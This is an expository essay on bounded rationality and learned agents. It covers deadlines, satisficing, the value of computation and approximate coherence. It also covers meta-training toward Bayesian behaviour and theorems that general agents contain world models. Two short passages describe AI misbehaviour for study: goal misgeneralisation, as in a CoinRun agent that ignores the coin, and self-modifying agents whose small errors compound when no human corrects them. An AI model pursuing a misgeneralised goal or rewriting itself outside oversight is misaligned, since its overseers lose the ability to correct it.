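When the deadline is random, running two methods in sequence can work better than running either one alone. Suppose a mail-sorting machine must read the zip code on each letter before the next letter arrives, which could be at any time in the next 12 seconds with equal probability. A quick method takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, and a careful method takes 6 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The quick method alone sorts 50% of letters correctly, and the careful method alone sorts 45%. Running the quick method first and then the careful one sorts 60%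 correctly, because the machine has an answer to use after 2 seconds and replaces it with a more reliable one after 8.

For a simulated mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian built sequences from 40 neural networks with different running times. Overall performance peaked at about 6 letters a minute for both the best sequence and the best single network. At that rate, the sequence scored about 7% higher on a measure that combined accuracy, speed and the number of rejected letters, without using extra computing power. It also handled less predictable arrival times better than the single network did. The size of the gain depends on how they assumed accuracy improves with running time.

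They doubt that anyone can achieve strict bounded optimality for much larger sets of programs, so they also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on hardware M in any environment of complexity n. The program has the weaker property if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀, where kM is the same hardware running k times as fast. In other words, the program would match any rival in hard environments if it had a sufficiently faster machine.

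This looser standard lets a designer build one program for many kinds of deadline. The program runs the best procedure for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose the deadline turns out to be t seconds. The first run designed for at least t seconds lasts less than 2t seconds, and the earlier runs together take less time than that run. The program therefore finishes this run within 4t seconds, or within t seconds on hardware four times as fast.

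A fourfold difference in speed can matter a great deal in a factory. If program A ran at a quarter of its normal speed, it would match its original performance on a machine four times as fast. But on the existing machine, it would handle only 15 of every 60 parts and earn 91.5 a minute instead of 366.

### Stopping at a good enough answer

The economist Herbert Simon argued much earlier that real people and firms have limited time and limited ability to deliberate. In his account of "satisficing", an agent sets an aspiration level, considers options until one reaches that level, and chooses that option.

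Suppose the inspection machine can try camera settings before a shift. Each setting is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and each trial subtracts 0.2 from the final payoff.

| Aspiration level | Average number of trials | Average value of the setting chosen | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 9.75 | 5.75 |

The best level is 8. When a machine has found a setting worth exactly 8, one more trial has a 20% chance of finding a better one. The average improvement in that case is 1, so the expected gain from the trial is 0.2, which equals its cost.

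When the designer can calculate the aspiration level like this, satisficing is a way of maximizing expected utility after costs. Choosing the level is harder when the designer doesn't know what the options are like. Russell and Subramanian think Simon's work is useful for describing how people and organizations behave, but they say it didn't produce a general method of design. Researchers could work out the best aspiration level for some problems, but not whether a different kind of program would do better than satisficing.

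### Whether to think for another second

The statistician I. J. Good called ordinary expected utility maximization "type I" rationality. He defined "type II" rationality as maximizing expected utility after allowing for the costs of deliberation. An agent can apply this idea one step at a time by estimating the value of each computation:

value of a computation = EU(act chosen after it) − EU(act the agent would choose now) − cost of the time

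The first term is an average over the computation's possible results. A computation, like a test, is worth doing only if it might change what the agent does.

On the inspection line, the agent can apply this formula to program B's extra second. A part that has failed the test is as likely to be good as defective, so the machine would scrap it, which is worth 0. Studying the scan would let the machine ship the part if it is good, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. If the part has passed, the machine would ship it anyway, so the scan helps only in the 1.2% of cases where the part is defective, and the gain is about 1.2.

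At 60 parts a minute, spending an extra second on one part means missing another, which loses 6.1. The extra second isn't worthwhile for either kind of part. At 30 parts a minute, the extra second loses nothing because the machine would otherwise be idle, so it should study every scan. At 40 parts a minute, the machine has 20 spare seconds each minute and should use them on failed parts first. Program C does this, assuming parts can wait briefly in a queue and the machine can set doubtful ones aside.

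| Parts per minute | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 366 | 240 | 366 |
| 40 | 244 | 240 | 296 |
| 30 | 183 | 240 | 240 |

These figures leave out the time it takes to decide whether to look again. If the machine spent a tenth of a second on that decision for every part, it would handle only about 55 parts a minute on the fastest belt. It would earn 333 instead of 366, even though it always decided correctly not to look again.

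*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) explains why this difficulty is general. Suppose finding the policy with the highest utility U is too hard, so the agent instead looks for the policy with the highest U − C, where C is the cost of evaluating it. This is another maximization problem with its own costs, and allowing for those creates a third problem, and so on without end. Each problem is usually harder than the one before. The paper concludes that thinking about thinking can be a useful technique but cannot provide a complete definition of rationality for a limited agent.

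Bounded optimality avoids this regress because the designer measures the program from outside. All the machine's thinking, including any thinking about thinking, takes time that reduces its earnings. The designer can also do much of this thinking beforehand and install a simple rule, such as "look again at a failed part only if no other part is waiting". According to Russell and Subramanian, Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general method for preparing parts of such reasoning in advance, so that a program can quickly estimate how a computation will affect its choice. Nobody has shown that the approximations in such methods are the best available.

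### Charging for information

Ortega and colleagues treat deliberation as a change in the probabilities with which an agent will choose each option. The agent starts with a distribution Q over the options, which reflects what it already knows about good choices. It ends with a distribution P, chosen to maximize

F[P] = Σ P(x) × U(x) − (1/α) × Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far P has moved from Q, and α sets the price of moving. The best distribution is

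P(x) = Q(x) × exp(α × U(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When α is close to 0, thinking is expensive and the agent follows its initial distribution. As α grows, the agent becomes more and more likely to choose the best option. This is closely related to the formula that Ortega and Lee used for cautious choice, but here it describes limits on deliberation.

Suppose the machine starts out equally likely to ship untested, scrap untested or use the test, and these options have utilities of −1, 0 and 6.1 respectively. With α at 0.1, it chooses the test about 49% of the time and earns 2.8 per part on average. With α at 0.5, it chooses the test 93% of the time and earns 5.6.

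A machine can make such choices without comparing all the options. It draws an option from Q and accepts it with probability exp(α × (U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility possible. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the example, it needs about 1.5 draws on average with α at 0.1 and 2.8 with α at 0.5. The number of draws doesn't grow with the number of options, as long as good options stay just as common. Ortega and colleagues ran a simulation with a million options and found that extra searching brought smaller and smaller gains.

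The method's main assumption is that a single penalty for using information can represent every limit on the agent. On the inspection line, the limit is time. Two programs could change the machine's choice probabilities by the same amount but take very different times to run, so the designer would still have to measure their running times. A machine that remembered the best option it had drawn would also do at least as well as one that took the option it accepted, given the same number of draws. The formula therefore describes the best choice under a particular limit on information, not necessarily the best program for a particular computer.

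Resource-rational analysis applies a similar idea to human thought. Researchers ask which way of thinking would work best given limits on a person's time, memory and attention, then compare the answer with what people do. According to *Bounded Rationality*, some researchers argue that several quirks of human perception and choice result from shortcuts the brain uses to approximate Bayes's rule and expected utility. The textbook chapter also suggests that people's usual choices in Ellsberg's urn may save effort, because they know the chance of drawing a red ball but would have to work out the chance of drawing a black one.

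Resource-rational explanations are easier to test if the researcher measures the costs of thinking independently of the behavior being explained. If the researcher can adjust the costs to fit the behavior, almost any habit could be made to seem resource-rational. A machine's designer has an advantage because they can time the program directly.

### Plans that have no best version

In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher Pollock raises a different objection to the ideal, arguing that there is usually no optimal plan outside small, artificial problems.

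In one of his examples, an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 uses fewer resources, so this seems the better plan. But delivering it to office 2 and then recharging has a higher expected value than only delivering it to office 1. Delivering it to office 1 and then recharging is better still, and the robot can keep adding useful tasks to either plan. If a plan is acceptable only when no competing plan is better, the robot can't accept any of them.

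A plan for the agent's whole future would avoid this problem, since nothing could be added to it. But an agent that distinguished situations by only 300 yes-or-no properties would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) situations, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe.

A good plan doesn't always require such a calculation. Pollock describes a table with 300 blocks and, for each block, a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. The agent has 300 turns. Pressing a button costs $2, and the agent earns $100 for each block removed. Half the blocks are dry, and the arm always removes those. The other half are greasy, and the arm has only a 10% chance of removing one. Between turns, the agent can pay $1 to see which blocks remain. People quickly see that the best plan is to press each button once and never look. Pollock surveyed existing planning programs and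 reports that none could solve the problem and most couldn't represent it.

He proposes that an agent keep a "master plan" combining all the smaller plans it has adopted, and make a change C to the master plan M whenever

EV(M with the change) − EV(M) > 0

where EV is expected value. The agent acts on the best master plan it has found so far and keeps looking for improvements. This differs from satisficing, because a satisficer stops looking once a plan is good enough, and it may also reject a plan that is better than nothing because it falls below the aspiration level.

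The argument works well against searching for a best plan, because plans can be extended indefinitely. It works less well against bounded optimality, because a given computer can run only a finite number of programs. Pollock's rule also leaves open which changes the agent should consider and how long it should spend on them, so the designer needs a way to compare programs that differ on these points. Under his rule, the agent accepts any improvement, even one that took an hour to find and gains almost nothing, because the rule doesn't count the time spent searching.

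### Getting closer to the ideal

If an agent can't be ideal, bringing it closer to the ideal isn't always an improvement. An agent that falls short in several ways can do worse after correcting one of them, which economists call the problem of the second best. For example, someone who is getting through a maze by following a wall may get lost if they leave it to take a shortcut.

Suppose the inspection machine's tester is broken, so it can only ship or scrap. It assigns a defect a probability of 5% when the true rate is 10%, and it assigns a shipped defect a utility of −200 when the correct value is −100. It calculates that shipping is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5, so it scraps every part. This is the right policy, because the two errors offset each other. If an engineer corrects only the utility, the machine calculates that shipping is worth 4.5, ships everything, and loses 1 per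 part on average.

Philosophers have looked for ways to approach the ideal without this drawback. An agent's probabilities are incoherent if they break the rules of probability, for example by failing to add up to 1. Babic writes in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue that thinkers who can't be fully coherent should still be approximately coherent, as measured by the distance from their probabilities to the nearest coherent set.

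Suppose the machine gives a part a 30% chance of being defective and a 50% chance of being good. If we measure its inaccuracy by adding the squares of its two errors, the nearest coherent probabilities are 40% and 60%.

| Probabilities (defective, good) | Inaccuracy if defective | Inaccuracy if good |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 50% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| 35%, 55% | 0.725 | 0.325 |
| 40%, 60% | 0.72 | 0.32 |
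| 30%, 70% | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Moving the probabilities straight toward the nearest coherent ones makes them more accurate whether the part is good or defective, even if the machine stops halfway. Raising only the 50% to 70% would also make them coherent, but much less accurate if the part is defective.

In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek summarizes a further result from Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*. Any incoherent probabilities can be adjusted toward coherence in a way that both guarantees greater accuracy and reduces the sure losses a clever bettor could inflict. Konek thinks the argument needs a small change, because avoiding sure losses is not the main thing that makes probabilities good guides to action. Babic is more critical, arguing that comparisons of two incoherent agents' rationality depend too much on luck.

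Incoherent agents also need a new way to learn. Suppose the machine gives a 9% probability to "defective and fails", 9% to "good and fails", and 20% to "fails", although the first two should add up to the third. When a part fails, dividing each of the first two by 20% gives 45% for defective and 45% for good, leaving 10% unaccounted for. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that the standard Bayesian rule isn't defined for such agents. They extend one of the usual arguments for the rule, based on plans that expose an agent to a guaranteed loss, to find a property that updating plans should have even when the starting probabilities are incoherent.

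These results support approximating the ideal when the agent knows which direction to move in. They don't guarantee better decisions in every problem. In the broken tester example, the machine's probabilities were perfectly coherent throughout.

### Small errors and self-modification

Small departures from the ideal can also grow if an agent can change its own program. Everitt and colleagues proved that the ability to self-modify does not harm a perfectly rational agent that foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its present goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the same ability can do harm if the agent sometimes makes slightly suboptimal choices.

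In their model, rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent discounts later ones by a factor γ. Its choices may fall short of the best by up to ε. After t steps in which it could modify itself, the worst-case loss of value from then on is

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

With γ at 0.9, the most the agent can earn from any point onward is 10 in discounted value. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss starts at 0.01 but reaches the full 10 by step 67, because discounting makes distant losses look small. Losing everything from step 67 onward lowers the discounted value at the first step by only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01. An agent that allows itself errors of 0.01 might therefore adopt a program that will eventually ruin it. Heavier discounting makes the possible loss grow faster.

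Tětek and colleagues found no such growth when the agent chose perfectly but had slightly wrong utilities, beliefs or discounting. Such an agent still loses value, but the loss doesn't increase over time because the agent has no reason to adopt a program that looks worse by its own standards. The kind of error an agent makes therefore matters more here than how close the agent is to the ideal.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every slightly imperfect agent will reach them. They assume that the agent can change any part of itself at any time and that no human corrects it. The result therefore doesn't apply if a designer prevents unapproved changes or checks each new program against the original goal.

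### The designer's share of the work

A critic can object that bounded optimality only moves the difficulty from the machine to its designer. The definition requires a probability for every environment and a search through every program the hardware can run. No designer could test all of those programs. Russell and Subramanian note that a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, a modest amount even in 1995, could hold any of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs.

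One reply is that the designer can search before the belt starts, with more time and a larger computer, and can use the result many times. Suppose a programmer spends a week, at a cost of 5,000, finding a program that earns 0.1 more per part. At 60 parts a minute, the program recovers that cost in about 14 hours. The machine could not repeat the search for each part, because a new part arrives every second.

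The designer can also limit the search to a manageable class of programs, as with the lists of procedures in the mail sorter, and can let the machine learn some of what the designer doesn't know. Russell and Subramanian proved a bound for this case. Suppose each learned procedure falls short of the best one with the same running time by at most ε, and the estimate of its quality is wrong by at most ε_q. The program built from these procedures then falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most

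ε + 2ε_q

with high probability. If those errors are 0.1 and 0.05 per part, the shortfall is at most 0.2 per part. The learner doesn't need to assume that any of its procedures is exactly right, so the result doesn't depend on realizability. But the proof does assume that the designer knows the running times and how the deadlines vary, and that the environment stays the same.

If the environment keeps changing, a small program may have to keep rewriting itself, as Russell and Subramanian acknowledge. Work by Tětek and colleagues suggests that such a program would need protection against small errors in choosing its replacements. The designer's advance work is also less useful to an agent like the planetary rover Pollock imagines, which keeps meeting situations nobody planned for. But on the inspection line, where the same decision comes up 60 times a minute, the designer can run each candidate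 program for a shift and compare the earnings.

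## What training pushes a learned agent towards

Machine learning automates something like running each candidate program for a shift and keeping the best one. A training algorithm runs a neural network, scores the results, and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve the score. Nobody writes the resulting decision rule, but the designer can still ask what kind of rule scores well. The clearest answers come from meta-training, in which one system is trained on many tasks drawn from a distribution and so learns to adapt within each task.

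### Predicting a new coin

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why meta-training a system with memory rewards Bayes-optimal behaviour, even if nobody programs Bayes's rule into it; coin flips are the simplest case.

1. At the start of each episode, the trainer clears the system's memory and draws a coin. The coin's bias, which is its chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The system never sees the bias.
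2. Before each toss, the system gives a probability of heads. It then pays a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the side that came up.
3. Over many episodes, the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty.
4. The system can't tell apart two episodes with the same tosses so far, so it makes the same prediction in both. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is the proportion of all such episodes in which the next toss lands heads.
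5. Coins that often produce those tosses are common among the matching episodes, and coins that seldom do are rare. Their proportions are the posterior probabilities that Bayes's rule would give, so the best prediction is the Bayesian one.

As with the unknown slot machine earlier, the Bayesian prediction after h heads in n tosses is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the system should therefore give heads a probability of 0.67, not 0.75. Out of 30,000 episodes, about 6,000 begin with 3 heads in 4 tosses. Many of these involve nearly fair coins that landed heads more often than tails by chance. The fifth toss lands heads in about 4,000 of the 6,000. On that toss, the average loss (using natural logarithms) would be 0.654 for a prediction of 0.75 and 0.637 for a prediction of 0.67, so training moves the system toward 0.67.

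The distribution of training tasks acts as the prior. If half the training coins had a bias of 0.4 and the other half 0.6, the best prediction after the same four tosses would be 0.54.

After training, the weights stay fixed, and the system doesn't have to multiply any probabilities. Its memory only needs to keep what matters for the next prediction, which for coin tosses is the number of heads and the number of tails. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory states, they saw a grid very like the one a program would use to count heads and tails.

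The argument requires that the network can represent the Bayesian rule, that training finds it, and that the task the system later faces is among those in the training distribution. The last condition is realizability again. The argument also gives no guarantee for sequences longer than those in training.

### From predictions to choices

Training a system to choose is harder than training it to predict, because its choices determine the data it receives next. The kind of Bayesian behaviour the system learns depends on how the trainer scores it.

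Suppose the trainer knows the best act in every task and trains the system to predict that act. The system isn't told which task it is in, so its best prediction gives each act the posterior probability that the act is best. An agent that chooses acts with these probabilities is using Thompson sampling. In the earlier slot-machine example, it has a 40% chance of trying the unknown machine first, however many pulls remain.

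Training on total reward instead favours the Bayes-optimal policy, which starts with the unknown machine if four pulls remain and the known one if three remain. This policy is harder to learn because the trainer has no correct answers to show the system and must improve the policy while it is producing the data.

A system that learns from experts must also make its own choices during training. If an expert who knows the task makes those choices instead, they reveal information about the task, and the system learns to rely on it. When the system later acts alone, it treats its own guesses as if they were an expert's choices and therefore evidence about the task.

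### The first detailed test

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the Bayesian solution. Ten involved predicting outcomes, such as coin flips or draws from a bell curve with an unknown average. The other four involved choosing between two slot machines. They trained ten recurrent networks for each task, in episodes of 20 steps.

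For the prediction tasks, the researchers gave the network and the Bayesian solution the same observations and compared the probabilities each produced. For the slot machines, they compared rewards, since several different policies can be equally good. After training, they found the networks' behaviour "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayesian solution. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training but reached the same solution.

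They also compared the agents' memory states by training a small network to translate one agent's state into the other's, then checking whether the second agent produced the right output from the translated state. Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian agent worked well. The other direction was less accurate, probably because the trained networks stored more information than they needed. For example, a Bayesian coin predictor has the same memory state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a trained network may have a different state for each.

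Good translation of memory states is weak evidence by itself, and the match in outputs is more convincing. In the slot-machine tasks, the states of untrained networks often translated about as well as those of trained ones, because a large random network keeps a separate trace of almost every history.

Memory also mattered. Networks that could see only the last few steps did much worse, and in some tasks, letting them see the whole episode did not close the gap. Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks with known solutions, and they warn that in harder tasks the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may fail to reach it.

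### Does a transformer sample from a posterior?

Recent work is mostly on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer can use the record of an episode to adapt to the task without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

One such system, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns from correct answers as described above. Its trainers show it records of pulls and payouts from many slot-machine problems and teach it to name the best machine in each. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it would choose by Thompson sampling. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does so in practice, using two conditions that any Thompson sampler must meet.

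One condition is that irrelevant details don't affect the agent's choices. If each machine's payout probabilities stay fixed, an agent should choose the same way after any two records with the same number of pulls and the same total payout for each machine. Chen and colleagues tested this by sorting the records by payout, or replacing the payouts with others that had the same average, and checking whether the choice probabilities changed.

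The other condition, called the martingale property, is that an agent should not be able to predict which way its own beliefs will move. The ideal coin predictor meets it. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average of these, weighted by how likely the predictor thinks each result is, is

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

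To test this in transformers, Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards, so the models could generate imaginary continuations of a record.

The original system and both variants failed every test for irrelevant details, and the variants failed all but two of the martingale tests. Still, one variant earned nearly as much as Thompson sampling in problems where payouts followed a bell curve. Redesigning the network to ignore the order of the record guaranteed that the models would pass the sorting test, but they still failed the others.

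These results show that the models are not exact posterior samplers, but they give little indication of how far off the models are. Chen and colleagues report mainly p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if the condition held. Each test for irrelevant details used 5,000 problems, so even a small consistent deviation can produce an extremely small p-value. The martingale tests also started from only one record for each problem type and data collection method.

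Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, found a close match in the simpler coin task. They trained a transformer on coins with evenly spread biases. Its only output is a probability of heads, which doesn't reveal how sure it is about the bias. A prediction of 0.67 should be much less firm after 4 tosses than after 400. Fortini and colleagues recovered this hidden uncertainty from how far each toss moved the prediction. If g_k is the prediction after k tosses, the variance of the implied posterior after n tosses is approximately

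(1/n²) × Σ k² × (g_k − g_(k−1))²

The factor k² is there because an ideal predictor reacts less to each new toss as the record grows. For a sequence of 200 tosses, the recovered distribution closely matched the exact Bayesian posterior.

Fortini and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, violates the martingale property. Meta-training can therefore bring a network close to Bayesian predictions without giving it every property of an exact Bayesian reasoner.

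### When the network learns a narrower prior

Suppose the trainer draws only two coins from the even spread, with biases of 0.2 and 0.9, and uses them in every episode. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the system could still predict heads with probability 0.67, treating the coin as a fresh draw from the spread. But it would score better in training by predicting 0.84, because the coin is probably the one with a bias of 0.9. Both predictions are Bayesian, but they use different priors.

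A system that had memorized the two biases would do badly on a fair coin. Like the earlier machine that considered only two defect rates, it would become certain of the bias that fit the flips better, here 0.2, and keep predicting heads 20% of the time.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, using three kinds of task: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, fitting a straight-line relationship to data, and sorting items into two classes. They varied how many different tasks the transformers trained on and how long they trained, then compared each transformer with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor has a prior over only the tasks seen in training, while the generalizing predictor has a prior over the whole distribution those tasks came from.

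The transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalizing one when trained on many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalized at first but lost this ability as training continued. A designer who kept training such a system because its training score was still improving could make it worse at new tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A network that memorizes the training tasks predicts them better, but it needs a more complicated rule because it has to store every task. Training tends to find simple rules first, and a more complicated one takes over once the network has trained on enough data for the rule's better predictions to outweigh its complexity.

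As a simplified example, suppose memorizing carries a complexity penalty of 1,000 and improves the score by 0.01 per training example. Memorizing then becomes the preferred rule after 100,000 examples. If doubling the number of tasks doubles the penalty and halves the improvement, memorizing becomes preferred after 400,000 examples. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found that the time before memorizing takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

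Their full model treats the transformer's predictions as a weighted mixture of the two ideal predictors. With three fitted parameters, the model predicted the transformer's outputs very closely throughout training without using the network's weights. This is good evidence about how these small transformers behave, but it doesn't show that they calculate the mixture internally.

A network can also stall at a Bayesian rule that ignores part of the evidence. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines networks trained on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. It compares them with four Bayesian predictors, each of which either memorizes or generalizes and counts either single symbols or pairs. During training, the networks passed through distinct strategies, and their progress stalled for a while near the score of one predictor or another.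 A network that counts only single symbols misses how each symbol depends on the last. On the inspection line, it would count the failed parts but ignore that failures tend to come in runs when the press is worn.

### The same beliefs with different decisions

A system with the right posterior may still use it badly, because the reward determines what the system does with its beliefs. Suppose a shipped defect costs 1,000 instead of 100, and the machine can test a part twice, with independent errors. One test alone is useless, since the machine would scrap the part even after a pass. Two passes make a defect unlikely enough to justify shipping. Testing again after a pass, and shipping only after two passes, is worth about 4.5 per part after subtracting the cost of the tests. A machine that considered one test at a time would never run the first, even if it assigned the same probabilities to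 a defect.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, trained transformers on a similar problem. The agent has to identify a hidden target, and before answering it can spend a limited budget on consulting tools of known reliability. One group of models received a reward only for the final answer, reduced according to the cost of the tools used. Another received a reward after each tool call for immediate progress, such as becoming more certain, minus the cost of the call.

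Wu and colleagues compared the models with a full planner, which allows for everything it might learn later, and a one-step planner, which assumes it will have to answer after the next tool call. They used 1,024 situations in which the two planners clearly favoured different acts.

| Measure | Rewarded for the final answer | Rewarded for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Error when reading the posterior from the network | 0.021 | 0.024 |
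| Chose the full planner's act | 88.7% | 11.4% |
| Chose the one-step planner's act | 8.1% | 86.5% |

The first row comes from a simple decoder that Wu and colleagues trained to estimate the correct posterior from the network's internal activity. Its errors are small and nearly equal for the two groups of models, so both groups contained accurate information about the target. The decoder can't show whether a model uses that information when it chooses, and Wu and colleagues don't claim to have identified the algorithm the models use.

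They did find another sign that the models planned differently. When they raised the number of remaining tool calls from two to four without changing the evidence, choice probabilities shifted by 0.187 in the models rewarded for final answers, but by only 0.021 in the models rewarded for each step.

Wu and colleagues selected situations where the planners disagree, so the difference would matter less in ordinary use than the table suggests. On 256 randomly generated problems, the full planner would earn 0.770 on average and the one-step planner 0.716.

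Rewarding individual steps doesn't always cause this problem. Wu and colleagues proved that it is safe if, in every situation, all the acts that maximize the total step reward also maximize the final outcome. A step reward designed to meet this condition produced models that chose the full planner's act 87.9% of the time. In another experiment, as they gave each act more credit for the progress that followed it, the models' choices moved from the one-step planner's to the full planner's. The original contrast also appeared in a small pretrained language model that read ordinary English descriptions of the tools.

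### What a good training score leaves open

A training score averages over the situations that come up in training, so rare situations have little effect on it and those that never occur have none. Suppose a jam in the chute occurs once in a million parts, and the wrong response lowers the score for that part by 100. Learning the right response would raise the average score by only 0.0001 per part, so training has little effect on how the agent responds to jams. Training can also converge on a poor policy in situations it covers thoroughly, as it did for the learners whose environment contained a predictor.

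A more worrying possibility is that the system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the step reward itself favoured the wrong acts, but goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct in every training case.

Suppose the inspection machine has a camera instead of a test, and in training every defective part has a visible scratch and no good part does. "Scrap defective parts" and "scrap scratched parts" then describe the same behaviour, and both earn 9 per part. At a new factory, a tenth of the parts have cracks but no scratches. The rule the designer intended would still earn 9, because the camera shows cracks clearly. A machine that scraps scratched parts would ship everything and lose 1 per part.

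Both rules are optimal for the training distribution, so more training on the same parts can't distinguish between them. Which one the machine learns depends on other things, such as which is simpler for the network to represent. Adding cracked parts to the training data would help. If 1 part in 100 were defective without a scratch, the rule about scratches would lose an extra 1 per part on average, and training would push the machine away from it. But the designer has to think of the difference between scratches and defects before the machine encounters a part where it matters.

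Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles but often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

### Selection theorems

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth extended the question of what training favours to other selection processes, such as natural selection and competition for profit. He used the term "selection theorem" for a result about what kinds of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. Such a result might concern whether the surviving agents have a model of the world, probabilities or goals, and how these fit together.

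Ortega and colleagues' account of meta-training has this form, with Bayesian prediction as the trait that training favours. Money-pump arguments are meant to establish a similar result about maximizing expected utility, but Thornley's objections show that they need further premises.

Proving anything about an agent's internals is especially hard. The lookup machine performs as well as the calculating machine on an unchanging line, so selecting for performance there would not favour a machine that represents the defect rate. A theorem showing that an agent must have a world model therefore has to assume more than success at one fixed task.

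### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make that demand of agents that accept instructions. Such an agent takes a goal and a history and returns an act. A goal might be to reach a certain state at the next step, to reach it eventually, or to complete a sequence of up to n such subgoals in order. A goal can also let the agent choose which of two sequences to complete. For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

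Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can see the full state of its environment, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states must not change over time. Their theorem says that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out those probabilities. If P is the true probability that an act leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most

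√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between incompatible options. Suppose an attempt to repair a worn press succeeds 70% of the time. To learn this figure from the agent, an observer tells it to make 100 attempts, each starting from a worn press. The agent must either light a red lamp and then succeed at most k times, or light a green lamp and then succeed more than k times.

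A competent machine lights the green lamp if k is 40, because more than 40 successes are very likely, and the red lamp if k is 90. By trying different values of k, the observer finds that the machine switches at about 70, and infers that repairs work about 70% of the time. The machine couldn't choose well across all these goals unless its policy reflected a probability, even though it never states one.

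The bound on the error shrinks as goals get longer. If the true probability is 10% and δ is 0.1, the error could be as large as 14 percentage points when n is 11, but at most 1.4 points when n is 1,001. With n still at 1,001, the bound would be 1.9 points even if the agent had only half the best achievable chance of success. An agent can therefore fail often at long tasks and still have to contain an accurate model.

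Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the same n of 1,001 and δ of 0.1 allow an error of about 1.5 in 1,000. This is larger than the probability, so the agent could treat a rare breakdown as impossible.

The result also fails for agents that are optimal only for immediate goals, those due by the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover useful bounds on the probabilities from such an agent's choices. To get the press working by the next step, the machine needs only to identify the act most likely to succeed, not to estimate how likely that act is to succeed.

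The assumptions exclude many real environments, but some can be relaxed. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that fell well short of the required competence, and the models' error shrank as the agents handled longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state or that choose partly at random. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information to recover a model.

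Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related result in 2024 for agents that face many changes in their environment instead of many goals. An agent that keeps its regret low under a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate model of the environment's causes and effects. The proof works by finding the point at which a change makes the agent switch from one act to another, much as the inspection machine switches from shipping to scrapping when the defect rate passes 9.1%. It assumes, as in the original inspection problem, that the agent's act doesn't affect the states it is uncertain about.

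In these theorems, an agent "contains" a world model if someone can reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. The model need not exist as a separate component that the agent consults. A vast lookup table with the right act for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense.

The theorems also don't show that the agent has a utility function of its own. In the 2025 result, the goal is an input, so the agent could pursue opposite goals on successive days with the same world model. Richens and colleagues neither assume nor prove that the agent's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They reconstruct the world model from the agent's choices and the goals it was given, so an observer who doesn't know the goals can't use this method.

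A designer might therefore extract an accurate model of the press from a trained machine and still not know what the machine would do without instructions. The model would be the same whether the machine would keep the press in good repair or wear it out as fast as possible.

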